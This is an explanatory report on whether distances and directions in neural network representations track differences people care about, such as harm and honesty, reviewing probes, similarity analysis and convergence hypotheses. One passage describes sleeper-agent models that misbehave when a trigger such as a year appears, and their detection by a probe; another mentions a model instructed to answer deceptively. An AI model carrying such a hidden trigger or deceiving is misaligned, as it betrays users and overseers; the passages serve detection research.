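# Does distance inside neural representations track the differences people care about?

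## What it means for a distance in a network to track a difference

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a sound, into lists of numbers called representations, and computes its output from them. Two lists of the same length are two points in a space, so we can calculate the distance between them. Many people take this distance as a measure of how different the two inputs are. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in computational social science have come to use such distances as measures of novelty, creativity and bias.

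Value-relevant differences between inputs are those that matter to people for moral or practical reasons, such as whether a request is harmful, a statement is honest, or a decision is fair. Other differences are in a text's surface form, which includes its wording, length, format and style. A distance can respond to either kind, and the number alone does not show which. For example, an instruction to delete some backups and an instruction not to delete them have almost the same wording but opposite meanings.

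### From a text to a list of numbers

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a running list of numbers, or vector, which engineers call the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the sum of the token's starting vector and whatever each layer so far has added. A text of 20 tokens in a model with 32 layers therefore yields 640 vectors, each with perhaps several thousand numbers. The phrase "the representation of the text" is ambiguous unless someone specifies which of the 640 vectors to use or how to combine them.

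The vector usually comes from the last token, which can draw on everything before it, or from an average over all the tokens. The choice matters a good deal. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) asked a small Llama model to identify the emotion in an utterance, clustered the resulting vectors, and compared the clusters with emotion labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, vectors from the last position scored 0.171 and averages over the utterance scored 0.045. But the last position had an advantage in this set-up, because the model was about to name the emotion there. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026), a study of sentence vectors for grading speech transcripts, found last-token vectors generally worse than the alternatives. A third option is to let the model continue the text and average the vectors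 over what it generates. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) did this with image captions in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, and the resulting vectors matched the similarity structure of an image model better than vectors from the caption alone.

Choosing a layer raises the same difficulty. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for properties such as truthfulness and sentiment in three models, using layers slightly below the middle. When they tried ten depths, they found almost no improvement over that choice. For general sentence similarity in the older LLaMA-2, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, got their best results from later layers. In Qwen-3, they found that the best depth for one task was a poor predictor of the best depth for another. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational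 Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, avoided choosing a layer by giving the models the same similarity questions that people answer, because they saw no general way to identify which parts of a model carry human-like knowledge of meaning.

An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole word, text or image. It often comes from a model trained for this purpose, for instance by pulling the vectors of matching texts together. The internal state of a model that generates text is instead shaped by training to predict the next token. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two sentences. In one, a merger wins approval and the CEO says the deal was done. In the other, a patient recovers and the surgeon says the procedure was done. Just before the final word, the model has to predict nearly the same thing in both, so the two final-layer vectors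 may lie close together although one sentence is about business and the other about surgery. The example is an argument about what training rewards, not a measurement, but it fits the speech-transcript study, where the last token became competitive in models trained to embed.

### Distance, angle and projection

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. To calculate it, you subtract their coordinates, square the differences, add the squares and take the square root. The distance from (0,0) to (3,4), for example, is 5.

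Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, not on their lengths. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. The points (1,0) and (5,0) are 4 apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, so their cosine similarity is 1. Vectors at a right angle have a cosine similarity of 0, and vectors pointing in opposite directions have −1.

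A point's projection onto a direction is how far the point lies along that direction, ignoring the rest of its position. The point (3,4) has projection 4 along the direction (0,1). The distance between two points along a direction is the gap between their projections.

An invented example shows how these can disagree. Suppose a network represents each instruction with three numbers. The first two record wording, and the third records what the instruction asks for. Instruction A, "Delete the backups", is at (0,0,1). Its reversal B, "Do not delete the backups", is at (1,0,−1). A paraphrase C, "Please get rid of every stored copy", is at (4,3,1).

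| Measure (invented points) | A to reversal B | A to paraphrase C | Nearer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 2.24 | 5 | reversal |
| Distance along the meaning axis | 2 | 0 | paraphrase |
| Euclidean distance, meaning axis stretched fivefold | 10.05 | 5 | paraphrase |
| Cosine similarity | −0.71 | 0.20 | paraphrase |
| Cosine similarity, after adding (0,10,0) to every point | 0.98 | 0.96 | reversal |

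Plain Euclidean distance puts the reversal at less than half the distance of the paraphrase. Li and colleagues give the algebra. If one block of coordinates carries the property of interest and another carries everything else, the squared distance is the sum of the two blocks' contributions. From A to B, the reversal, the squared distance is 4 for meaning plus 1 for wording. From A to C, the paraphrase, it is 0 plus 25. The meaning coordinate is perfectly accurate here, but the paraphrase is still farther from A because wording varies over a larger range than meaning.

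Stretching the meaning axis fivefold reverses the order. The stretch adds no information, and if the next layer divided that coordinate by five, the network's outputs would not change.

Cosine similarity gives the answer one would want on the original points, though partly by luck: A happens to have no wording component, so only the meaning coordinate enters the sum of products. Shift all three points by the same amount and the Euclidean distances stay as they were, while cosine now favours the reversal. Real models do have shared offsets of this sort. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the last vectors of different prompts have an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and about 0.8 in Pythia, so a score of 0.8 would be remarkable in the first two and ordinary in the third. A common remedy, which the researchers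 behind *From Associations to Activations* (2026) applied, is to subtract the average vector before taking cosines. It removes the offset but it doesn't guarantee the right order. With the three invented points, centring gives 0.33 for the reversal and −0.84 for the paraphrase. (Three points are far too few for a sensible average, of course.)

So whether A is closer to its paraphrase or its reversal depends on the distance measure and on how much of the space each property takes up. Experiments are needed to find out where real models place reversed instructions.

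### Comparing a whole space with human judgment

To compare a network's distances with people's sense of likeness, researchers collect human similarity judgments. They ask people either to rate how alike two items are or to pick the odd one out of three. Given a lion, a tiger and a banjo, most people would pick the banjo.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems using the same set of items. For each system, the analyst builds a table of the dissimilarities between every pair of items, then correlates the two tables, often by rank. As Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) explain in *Representational geometry*, RSA is useful because the analyst doesn't have to match individual neurons or units across the systems. The method came from neuroscience, where the systems were brain regions. A high correlation is one form of representational alignment, the degree to which two systems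 agree on which items are similar.

A person who cares only about what is requested in each of the invented instructions would put A and C together and B equally far from both. The Euclidean distances are 2.24 between A and B, 4.69 between B and C, and 5 between A and C, and their rank correlation with the person's distances is −0.87. After the fivefold stretch, the correlation is +0.87.

RSA combines all pairs of items into one score, so a good score can hide errors on a few pairs. A hundred items make 4,950 pairs. If ten of those pairs each consist of an instruction and its reversal, the network could get all ten distances wrong and the correlation would hardly change.

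### Finding a single direction

One can look for a direction along which the property of interest varies, instead of using the whole distance. The simplest method, the difference of means, subtracts the average vector of examples that lack the property from the average vector of examples that have it. Wang and colleagues prompted models to imagine either seeing or hearing what a caption described, and subtracted the average "hear" vector from the average "see" vector. Projecting a caption's vector onto the result places the caption on a visual-auditory axis. The two kinds of prompt separated more clearly on this axis in larger models.

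The recipe picks up every difference between the two groups, including unwanted ones. Suppose the paraphrase C is the only example of "delete" and B is the only example of "do not delete". The difference between them is (3,3,2), which is mostly wording. Multiplying each instruction by this vector, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results gives scores of 23 for C, 1 for B and 2 for A, so A scores close to its own reversal, B, and far from its paraphrase, C. If the examples had instead been A and a reversal with otherwise identical wording, at (0,0,−1), the difference would have been (0,0,2), which reflects only meaning. Careful studies therefore use matched pairs, which are test items that differ in the property being studied but are as similar as possible in wording and other features.

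A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on labelled examples to recover a property from representations. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds up the results, so its weights also define a direction. This direction can differ from the difference of means because a probe can give less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within each group. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a probe with one trained on randomly assigned labels. If the second probe is nearly as accurate, the first probe's accuracy may come from its capacity to memorise.

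The usual measure of a probe or a direction is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Say two harmful requests score 3 and 5 and two harmless ones score 1 and 4. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and anything below 0.5 means negative cases tend to score above positive ones.

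High AUROC values are not rare. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the prompt. The researchers asked whether the model was doing something dangerous and subtracted the mean representation for one answer, "yes" or "no", from the mean for the other. Projecting onto the resulting direction identified triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to compute it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to triggered and untriggered inputs lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

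### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The network represents harmfulness" can mean three things. It can mean that inputs which differ in harmfulness are farther apart in the whole representation space than inputs which don't. A filter that flags new requests because they are close to known harmful ones depends on this. It can also mean that some direction in the space tracks harmfulness, even if overall distance does not. This is enough for a monitor built on a probe. Finally, it can mean that the model uses this part of the representation, so that changing it would change what the model does. Making a model more honest by editing its internal state requires the same to be true of its representation of honesty.

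Finding a direction that separates two groups does not show that overall distance tracks the difference between them. Kriegeskorte and Kievit illustrate this with dark and light dots on two parallel lines, each dark dot paired with a light one across the gap. A straight boundary separates the colours perfectly, but if the gap is narrow, a dot's nearest neighbour is its partner of the opposite colour. They also cite a brain imaging study by Brouwer and Heeger, in which activity in the early visual area V1 was distinct enough to tell which colour a person was seeing, but distances between the activity patterns did not match how similar the colours looked to people. Distances in V4, a later visual area, did match perceived similarity.

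Finding a direction that detects a property also doesn't establish that the model uses that direction, and the direction that best changes behaviour may not be the best detector. Sadeghi and Becker built a range of directions, from one that corrects for spread within each group to the plain difference of means. They tested how well each direction worked as a probe for detecting a property, and how well it worked for steering, which means adding it to the model's internal state to change behaviour. They held the disturbance to unrelated text constant. For truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the direction that detected the property best was not the one that changed behaviour most. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of means.

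In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a representation into thousands of simpler features, and ranked the features separately by alignment with the probe and by influence on the model's true-or-false answer. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing 16 features from the overlap flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random ones. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The probe-only features therefore had some effect too, though a smaller one.

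A property can also affect the output even where a probe barely detects it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. Parts of the middle layers drove the answer, although probes could hardly recover the count from them. In the final layer, probes easily recovered the count from the object positions, but those positions had no influence on the answer. Barez and colleagues also point out that if removing a direction changes nothing, the model may hold the same information somewhere else.

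### Four views and five disputes

Researchers disagree about how much this should worry people who rely on distances. Some think networks come to share human similarity judgments as they improve, so their distances are already roughly right. Others think the differences people care about lie along particular directions and should be measured there, not by the overall distance. Sceptics reply that a distance is no evidence about a value-relevant difference until someone has validated it for that purpose. A fourth group treats wrong distances as an engineering problem, to be fixed by training them to follow human judgment.

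These views differ on five questions. Do human similarity judgments capture what people care about, or mostly what kind of thing an item is? When meaning and wording conflict, as with the backups, does distance track the meaning or the wording? Do models represent harmfulness separately from the words that usually accompany it? Is there one direction for truth and honesty, or are there many that coincide only on easy examples? Do models represent different kinds of good, such as moral goodness and good grammar, separately?

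## The view that trained networks come to share human similarity

People who expect trained networks to end up with human-like distances argue that networks and people learn about the same world. A photograph of a lighthouse is a grid of pixels and the caption "a lighthouse at dusk" is a string of letters, but both come from the same scene. On this view, a network must learn the regularities of the world to predict either images or text well, and human perception has had to do the same. If there is one best way to organise those regularities, good networks and people should all approach it.

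*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of this idea. The name alludes to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, the shadows are the images and texts that networks are trained on.

Part of their argument is that training on more tasks narrows the range of representations a network can learn. Many representations are good enough for one task, such as telling cats from dogs, but far fewer are good enough for a thousand. Larger networks can also express more functions, so the best solution is more likely to be among them. And because training tends to favour simple solutions among those that fit the data, two very large networks should not fit the same data in needlessly different ways.

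Huh and colleagues also work out an idealised case in which the convergence is exact. Take a network that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together or come from unrelated moments. At its best, the sum of the products of two vectors' matching coordinates equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two observations:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

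P(a, b) is the chance that a and b occur together. Suppose forks appear in 1% of scenes and plates in 2%. If they were independent, they would appear together in 0.02% of scenes. If they appear together in 0.5%, the ratio is 25 and the PMI is about 3.2 (using natural logarithms), so training pushes their vectors towards the same direction. Assume that every event yields exactly one photograph and one caption, and that no two events share a photograph or a caption. The photographs then occur together as often as their captions do, so an image network and a text network learn the same table of products and therefore the same distances.

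Studies of colour test this view on real data and include a comparison with people. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models trained only on text place colour words at distances close to the distances people perceive between the colours. Huh and colleagues reproduced the result, then recovered roughly the same layout by counting how often colours occur near each other in photographs.

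### Counting shared neighbours

To compare an image network with a language model, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each item, they listed the ten nearest images according to the image network and the ten nearest captions according to the language model. The overlap score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all n items:

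overlap = (1/n) × Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in the two networks. If k is 10 and the lighthouse's two lists of neighbours share two items, the lighthouse scores 0.2.

Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with image networks, including image networks trained without any text. But the score reached only 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours in ten. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two unrelated networks would score k/(n−1) on average, where k is the number of neighbours compared and n is the number of items. Here that comes to about 0.1 shared neighbours in ten. The match is therefore about sixteen times better than chance, though more than eight neighbours in ten still differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong alignment.

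Gröger and colleagues found that two common practices inflate similarity scores. Researchers often test networks that have many numbers per vector on few items, which can make the networks look alike by chance. They also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deep networks more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched their images, repeating the whole procedure, and counting only the similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, scores that depend on all the distances at once mostly stopped rising with model quality. For one widely used score of this type, centred kernel alignment, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that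 networks come to agree on which items are near each other but not on how far apart items are, which they call the Aristotelian hypothesis.

Even the shared neighbours may reflect only coarse agreement. In a pool of 1,024 items, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other vehicle. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues enlarged the pool to 15 million items in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), the overlap between an image network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a pool that large, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the image network, but a caption about the same model of car for the language model. The size of the pool can't be the whole explanation, because pairs of image networks and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger pools. The overlap between images and text also held steady when Koepke and colleagues defined the neighbourhood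 as the nearest 1% of items, rather than a fixed number.

Image and language networks thus seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently. This complicates using distance to measure the differences people care about, since many of these fall within a category, such as the difference between a safe mushroom and a poisonous one. The trend for more capable language models to align more closely with image networks has also weakened. Recent language models align less than the 2024 trend predicted from their scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

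In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that only small neighbourhoods converge. They joined all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that two networks shared. This score covers the whole space, and it too generally rose with model size after correction for chance. Requiring the distances to match changed the results much more. At one setting, a shared pair of neighbours whose rescaled distances differ by 10% counts as only 0.39 of a match. The average overlap fell to 39% of its original value, which corresponds to a fairly small typical error of around 10%. But the advantage of larger models faded as the requirement became stricter, so there is less sign that distances converge as models grow.

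*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026) found closer geometric agreement between models by computing, for each word, the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation fitted on some of the words approximately mapped one model's vectors onto another's, including the vectors for words left out of the fitting. Rotations leave every distance unchanged, so this is a stronger match than shared neighbours. However, the result concerns the vectors that lead to words, not the representations of whole inputs.

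*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging to. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept the shared structure but reject the Platonic reading of it. They argue that the structure may come from human brains and surroundings, because people on Earth produced all the data. A structure with that origin would, if anything, be more likely to give distances that match human judgment.

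### Does a more accurate network agree more with people?

Overlap between two networks does not show that either resembles people. The largest collection of human judgments for testing whether a network does is *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023). It contains 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people of the odd one out among three objects, using photographs of up to 1,854 kinds of everyday object. An algorithm can turn such choices into a space by giving each object a list of numbers and adjusting the lists until the two objects that people leave together tend to be the closest pair.

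Du and colleagues also collected odd-one-out choices from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision. According to Ramidi and Scharp, Du's team fitted a 66-dimensional space to the human choices and a separate space to each model's choices. The dimensions of the models' spaces were easy to interpret (one was "animal-related", another "fine-grained pattern"), and the spaces aligned strongly with the human one.

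The main evidence against the convergence view comes from an earlier study of image networks. If better networks move towards human similarity, networks that classify images more accurately should agree more often with people about which of three images is the odd one out. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, using 1.46 million human choices. For each trio, they calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of representations and took the image outside the most similar pair as the network's choice. Guessing would match people a third of the time. The best attainable score was about 67%, because people often disagree with one another, for example over a knife, a table and a candelabra.

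Networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, had a correlation of only 0.099 with their agreement with people, accounting for about 1% of the variation between networks. Size and architecture had essentially no effect. But networks with the same architecture and different training objectives got substantially different scores. Networks trained on larger and more varied sets of images, or on images paired with text, came closer to people. Food and animals were easy to recover from the representations, while sports equipment and royal objects were not.

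Noise in the human data is a poor excuse for the networks, since a model fitted directly to human choices reached about 64%. (Muttenthaler and colleagues also improved the networks' agreement considerably by adjusting their distances to human choices, but that is a different proposal from waiting for convergence.)

Defenders of convergence can fairly reply that classifying ImageNet is a single task, and that they predict convergence only when networks must do well at many tasks. The better results from broader training fit this reply. It is harder to explain why, among the networks trained on images and text, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to agree less with people.

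### What later studies change

Studdiford and colleagues asked 77 language models which of two objects was more similar to a third, collecting 35,000 answers per model about 128 of the THINGS objects. The strongest predictor of a human-like space was instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests. Larger models also produced more human-like spaces, with a correlation of 0.45, but they tend to have wider layers and more training text. In a regression that included all these factors, layer width still predicted how human-like the space was, but the number of parameters explained nothing further.

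Some of the instruction-tuning effect may arise because models that follow instructions are better at answering the test question, whatever their representations are like. Other results are also evidence against a simple link between ability and human-like similarity. FastText, a far smaller system that assigns each word one fixed vector, aligned notably well with people, and some open models aligned better than GPT-5.4 despite much lower benchmark scores. The 2022 finding on size should therefore be stated less strongly for language models, but the finding that training matters more has held up.

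Vision-language models, which take both images and text, provide some of the most detailed matches with human similarity. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had several models rate the similarity of every pair among 360 photographs of rocks (64,620 pairs) on a scale from 1 to 9. They converted each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional map and aligned it with a map built from human ratings. For GPT-4o, the correlation with the human map was 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for red-green hue. The hue correlation rose to 0.80 when they allowed the model's map ten dimensions, so the ratings contained information about hue that eight dimensions had not captured well.

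Sanders and colleagues then used the maps to predict how people who had learned ten rock categories would sort 120 of the rocks. They assumed that similarity falls off exponentially with distance, and that people tend to choose the category whose known examples have the highest total similarity to the new rock. The maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted the human choices better than the map from human ratings did. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so the human map was noisy, which helps explain the result.

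The rock study and the study of 77 language models are both limited because they compare people's answers with models' answers. A model can answer a question about similarity using anything it has learned, including what people have written on the subject, even if the distances between its internal vectors are quite different. Sanders and colleagues did measure internal distances in some image encoders and classifiers. These generally matched human similarity between rock categories less well than the vision-language models' ratings did, and they barely captured hue, with correlations of 0.09 for one encoder and 0.009 for one classifier. Because these were different models, the comparison can't show how much less closely a single model's distances match human similarity than its answers do. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) provides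 more direct support for text. It used distances between language models' internal vectors to predict more than 450,000 human odd-one-out choices, and reports that human-like concepts emerge from predicting text.

A model's internal distances also change with the prompt. Wang and colleagues gave a language model the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a fried rice dish, and let it continue the text. It wrote about geography, and the nearest captions included ones about a Sri Lankan lizard and a Korean–Chinese cultural centre. When the prompt told the model to imagine seeing the caption, it described the food, and the nearest captions were about other dishes. Both sets of neighbours are reasonable, but only the second matches how the captioned photographs look.

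The best recent evidence on internal distances comes from a study of everyday scenes, *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception in the Human Brain?* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026). It used data from people who had arranged 100 photographs on a screen by similarity. Vision-language models described the photographs, language models trained only on text turned the descriptions into vectors, and the researchers compared the distances between vectors with the human arrangements. The best of these caption embeddings matched these arrangements more closely than any of six image networks did. One combination came near the limit set by disagreement among the participants.

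The only combinations that did this well used detailed machine-written captions and text embedders, which are models with extra training on tasks such as search and judging whether two texts are similar in meaning. On captions written by people, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 all did worse than the text embedders. Bavaresco and colleagues picked the best layer for each participant, which may have favoured deeper models somewhat, for the reason Gröger and colleagues give. A likely explanation for the main result is that a caption leaves out much of the lighting, texture and camera angle and keeps what a person would mention. If so, the match is due in good part to the caption and the embedder's training objective, which makes it weaker evidence that any sufficiently good network will arrive at human distances.

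### Mostly things one can photograph

Nearly all of this evidence concerns objects, colours, rocks and scenes. Studdiford and colleagues repeated their analysis with 213 emotion words and again found that instruction tuning and wider layers were associated with human-like similarity. That extends the result to abstract words, but telling grief from joy is still very different from telling an honest answer from a misleading one.

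The argument for convergence is also weaker for moral and practical differences. It requires images and text to carry the same information, and Huh and colleagues concede that an image cannot easily convey a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech". A photograph of someone handing over an envelope can look the same whether the envelope contains a gift or a bribe. Text can record the difference, but the derivation from co-occurrence does not guarantee that a network will place gifts and bribes far apart. Poison and antidote appear in many of the same passages, so a network that reproduced their co-occurrence perfectly could still place them close together.

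## The view that what people care about lies along particular directions

Some researchers think the overall distance between two representations is the wrong thing to measure, because it adds together all the differences between two texts, including topic, length, language and tone. On this view, anyone who cares about harm should find the direction along which harmfulness varies and compare the texts' positions on it. For example, the representations of poison and antidote can be close together in a network's space and still be far apart along a direction from harmful to healing.

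People's comparisons also depend on which property they are comparing. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) point out in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* that dolphins and alligators are similar in size, somewhat different in intelligence and very different in how dangerous they are. A single distance between the two words cannot match all three judgments.

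### A clear direction and an uninformative distance

Suppose harmful and harmless requests form two clouds of points whose means are 4 apart along the harm direction and equal along every other direction. Within each cloud, the variance is 1 along the harm direction and 199 summed over the other directions.

The average squared distance between two random points from the same cloud is twice the total variance, or 400, because both points scatter around the mean. For two points from different clouds, we add the squared gap between the means, which gives 400 + 4² = 416. The corresponding ordinary distances are roughly 20 and 20.4, and individual pairs vary far more than this difference. If the variance is spread evenly over 200 directions and the data are normally distributed, a harmful–harmless pair is farther apart than a same-cloud pair only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

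If we use only the harm direction and put a threshold halfway between the two means, each mean is 2 away from the threshold. The standard deviation is 1, so a request is misclassified only if it is more than two standard deviations from its own mean, toward the other mean. For normally distributed data, this happens in about 2.3% of cases. The AUROC is about 0.998.

This problem affects distances between individual items. If we have enough labelled examples to calculate both means, we can compare a new request's distances to the two means, and the error falls back to 2.3%. The irrelevant variation adds the same amount to both distances, so it cancels out. But this comparison is equivalent to projecting the request onto the difference of means.

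Distance tracks a property better when the property accounts for more of the variation. With means 20 apart, the average squared distances would be 400 and 800, and distance would work well. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that the harm direction in real models was about 82° from the direction in which harmless prompts vary most. This is consistent with a property that lies mostly outside the main direction of variation, but it is weak evidence, because two random directions in a thousand-dimensional space would also be nearly perpendicular.

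### Scales between opposite words

Grand and colleagues tested the idea on GloVe, a word embedding built from counts of which words occur together in about 42 billion words of web text. Their method, semantic projection, places items on a scale between opposite words. To make a size scale, they took "large", "big" and "huge" for one end and "small", "little" and "tiny" for the other. They subtracted the vector for each word at the small end from the vector for each word at the large end and averaged the nine differences, without using any human ratings. Projecting the vector for "horse" onto this average gives the horse's position on the scale.

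They compared the scales with people's ratings for 52 combinations of category and property, such as animals by danger or clothing by cost, with 25 people rating each. The median correlation was 0.47. For a typical combination, the scale put two items in the same order as the raters did in 65% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The correlation was highest for first names by gender, at 0.94, and was −0.15 for cities by cost. Disagreement among the raters can't explain most of the failures, because their ratings were highly reliable. Danger, the property most relevant to this report, worked for every category they paired it with.

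They also tried projecting the same vectors onto the words for one end alone, without subtracting the opposite. This gave a median correlation of just 0.06, and measuring each item's distance to either end did even worse. This is probably because "big" and "small" are both common adjectives used for the same things, and subtraction cancels what they share. These results are good evidence that a direction can recover a judgment that distance misses, although a correlation of 0.47 leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained. Using a direction also requires someone to decide in advance which scale matters, whereas a general measure of distance doesn't.

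### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features of their inputs as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the hypothesis's prominence to a 2013 finding that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is approximately "man" minus "woman". They counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

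Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, observe that "linear" can mean that pairs of words differing in one concept have parallel differences, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector changes the concept without changing others. They prove that these meanings are connected at the last layer of a language model. There, the model has a vector λ(x) for the text so far and a vector γ(y) for each possible next word, and it chooses words with probability

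P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where the dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The log odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). If the difference between "woman" and "man" is parallel to this one, and so on for every such pair, a single direction measures the concept for all of them.

This formula also shows why ordinary angles and distances can mislead. For example, two concepts might have the perpendicular directions (1,1) and (1,−1). If we multiply the first coordinate of every word vector by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every text vector by 10, every product stays the same, so the model makes the same predictions. But the concept directions become (10,1) and (10,−1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Training depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't favor either set of angles.

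Park and colleagues propose choosing the geometry so that concepts which can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the gender it expresses, are perpendicular. They call this a causal inner product, and estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

If the two coordinates of the word vectors in the example originally each had a variance of 1 and were uncorrelated, the first has a variance of 100 after the stretch. The new product is then (10 × 10)/100 − (1 × 1)/1 = 0, so the two concepts are perpendicular again.

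They tested 27 concepts in a LLaMA-2 model, most of them grammatical or about translation. For 26, word pairs lined up with the concept's average direction much better than random pairs did, even when they left the tested pair out of the average. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the male-to-female vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". In a similar test, adding the vector did not change the choice between "king" and "King".

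The perpendicular angles are weaker evidence than the experiments in which adding a vector changed the next word. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such angles turn up practically everywhere, including between concepts that should not be independent. The experiments, however, cover only the last layer and concepts that pairs of single words can express. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness has no such pairs. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal.

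The strongest version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, is false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weaker version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that feature wasn't one of them. Lee and colleagues recommend limiting the claim to one feature in one model, at one layer and on one dataset.

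Whether a linear probe finds a direction for a feature can depend on how the feature is defined. When researchers trained linear probes on a model of the board game Othello to tell black pieces from white ones, the probes were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes trained to tell "my piece" from "your piece" reached 99%. Similarly, a model could lack a direction for harmfulness as one group of people defines it but have a clear one for a related property.

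### How to find a direction

The usual methods for finding a property's direction all start with the network's representations of labelled examples, some with the property and some without. One method, the difference of means, subtracts one group's average from the other's and ignores how much the representations vary within each group.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) adds a correction for that variation. After calculating the two means, the analyst subtracts each example's group mean from it and computes the covariance of what remains, Σ. The direction is

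w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the means with and without the property. Of all directions, this one has the largest gap between the groups relative to the spread within them.

Suppose the two groups' means are 4 apart in the first coordinate and equal in the second. Within each group, the first coordinate has a variance of 2, the second has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1, so they tend to rise and fall together. The difference of means points along (1,0). Along that direction the gap is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so a midpoint threshold misclassifies about 7.9% of cases. LDA gives the direction (1,−1), where the gap is still 4 but the variance is only 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, which reduces the error to 2.3%. The second coordinate carries no information about the property by itself, but subtracting it cancels some of the noise in the first.

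Logistic regression models the probability of the property as 1/(1 + exp(−(w · h + b))), where h is the representation. It adjusts the weights w and the offset b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights, and doesn't compute a mean or a covariance. If the two groups are completely separable and the penalty is tiny, the direction of w approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between them. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) shows with hypothetical data how w can tilt away from the direction that carries the property because this reduces interference from another feature.

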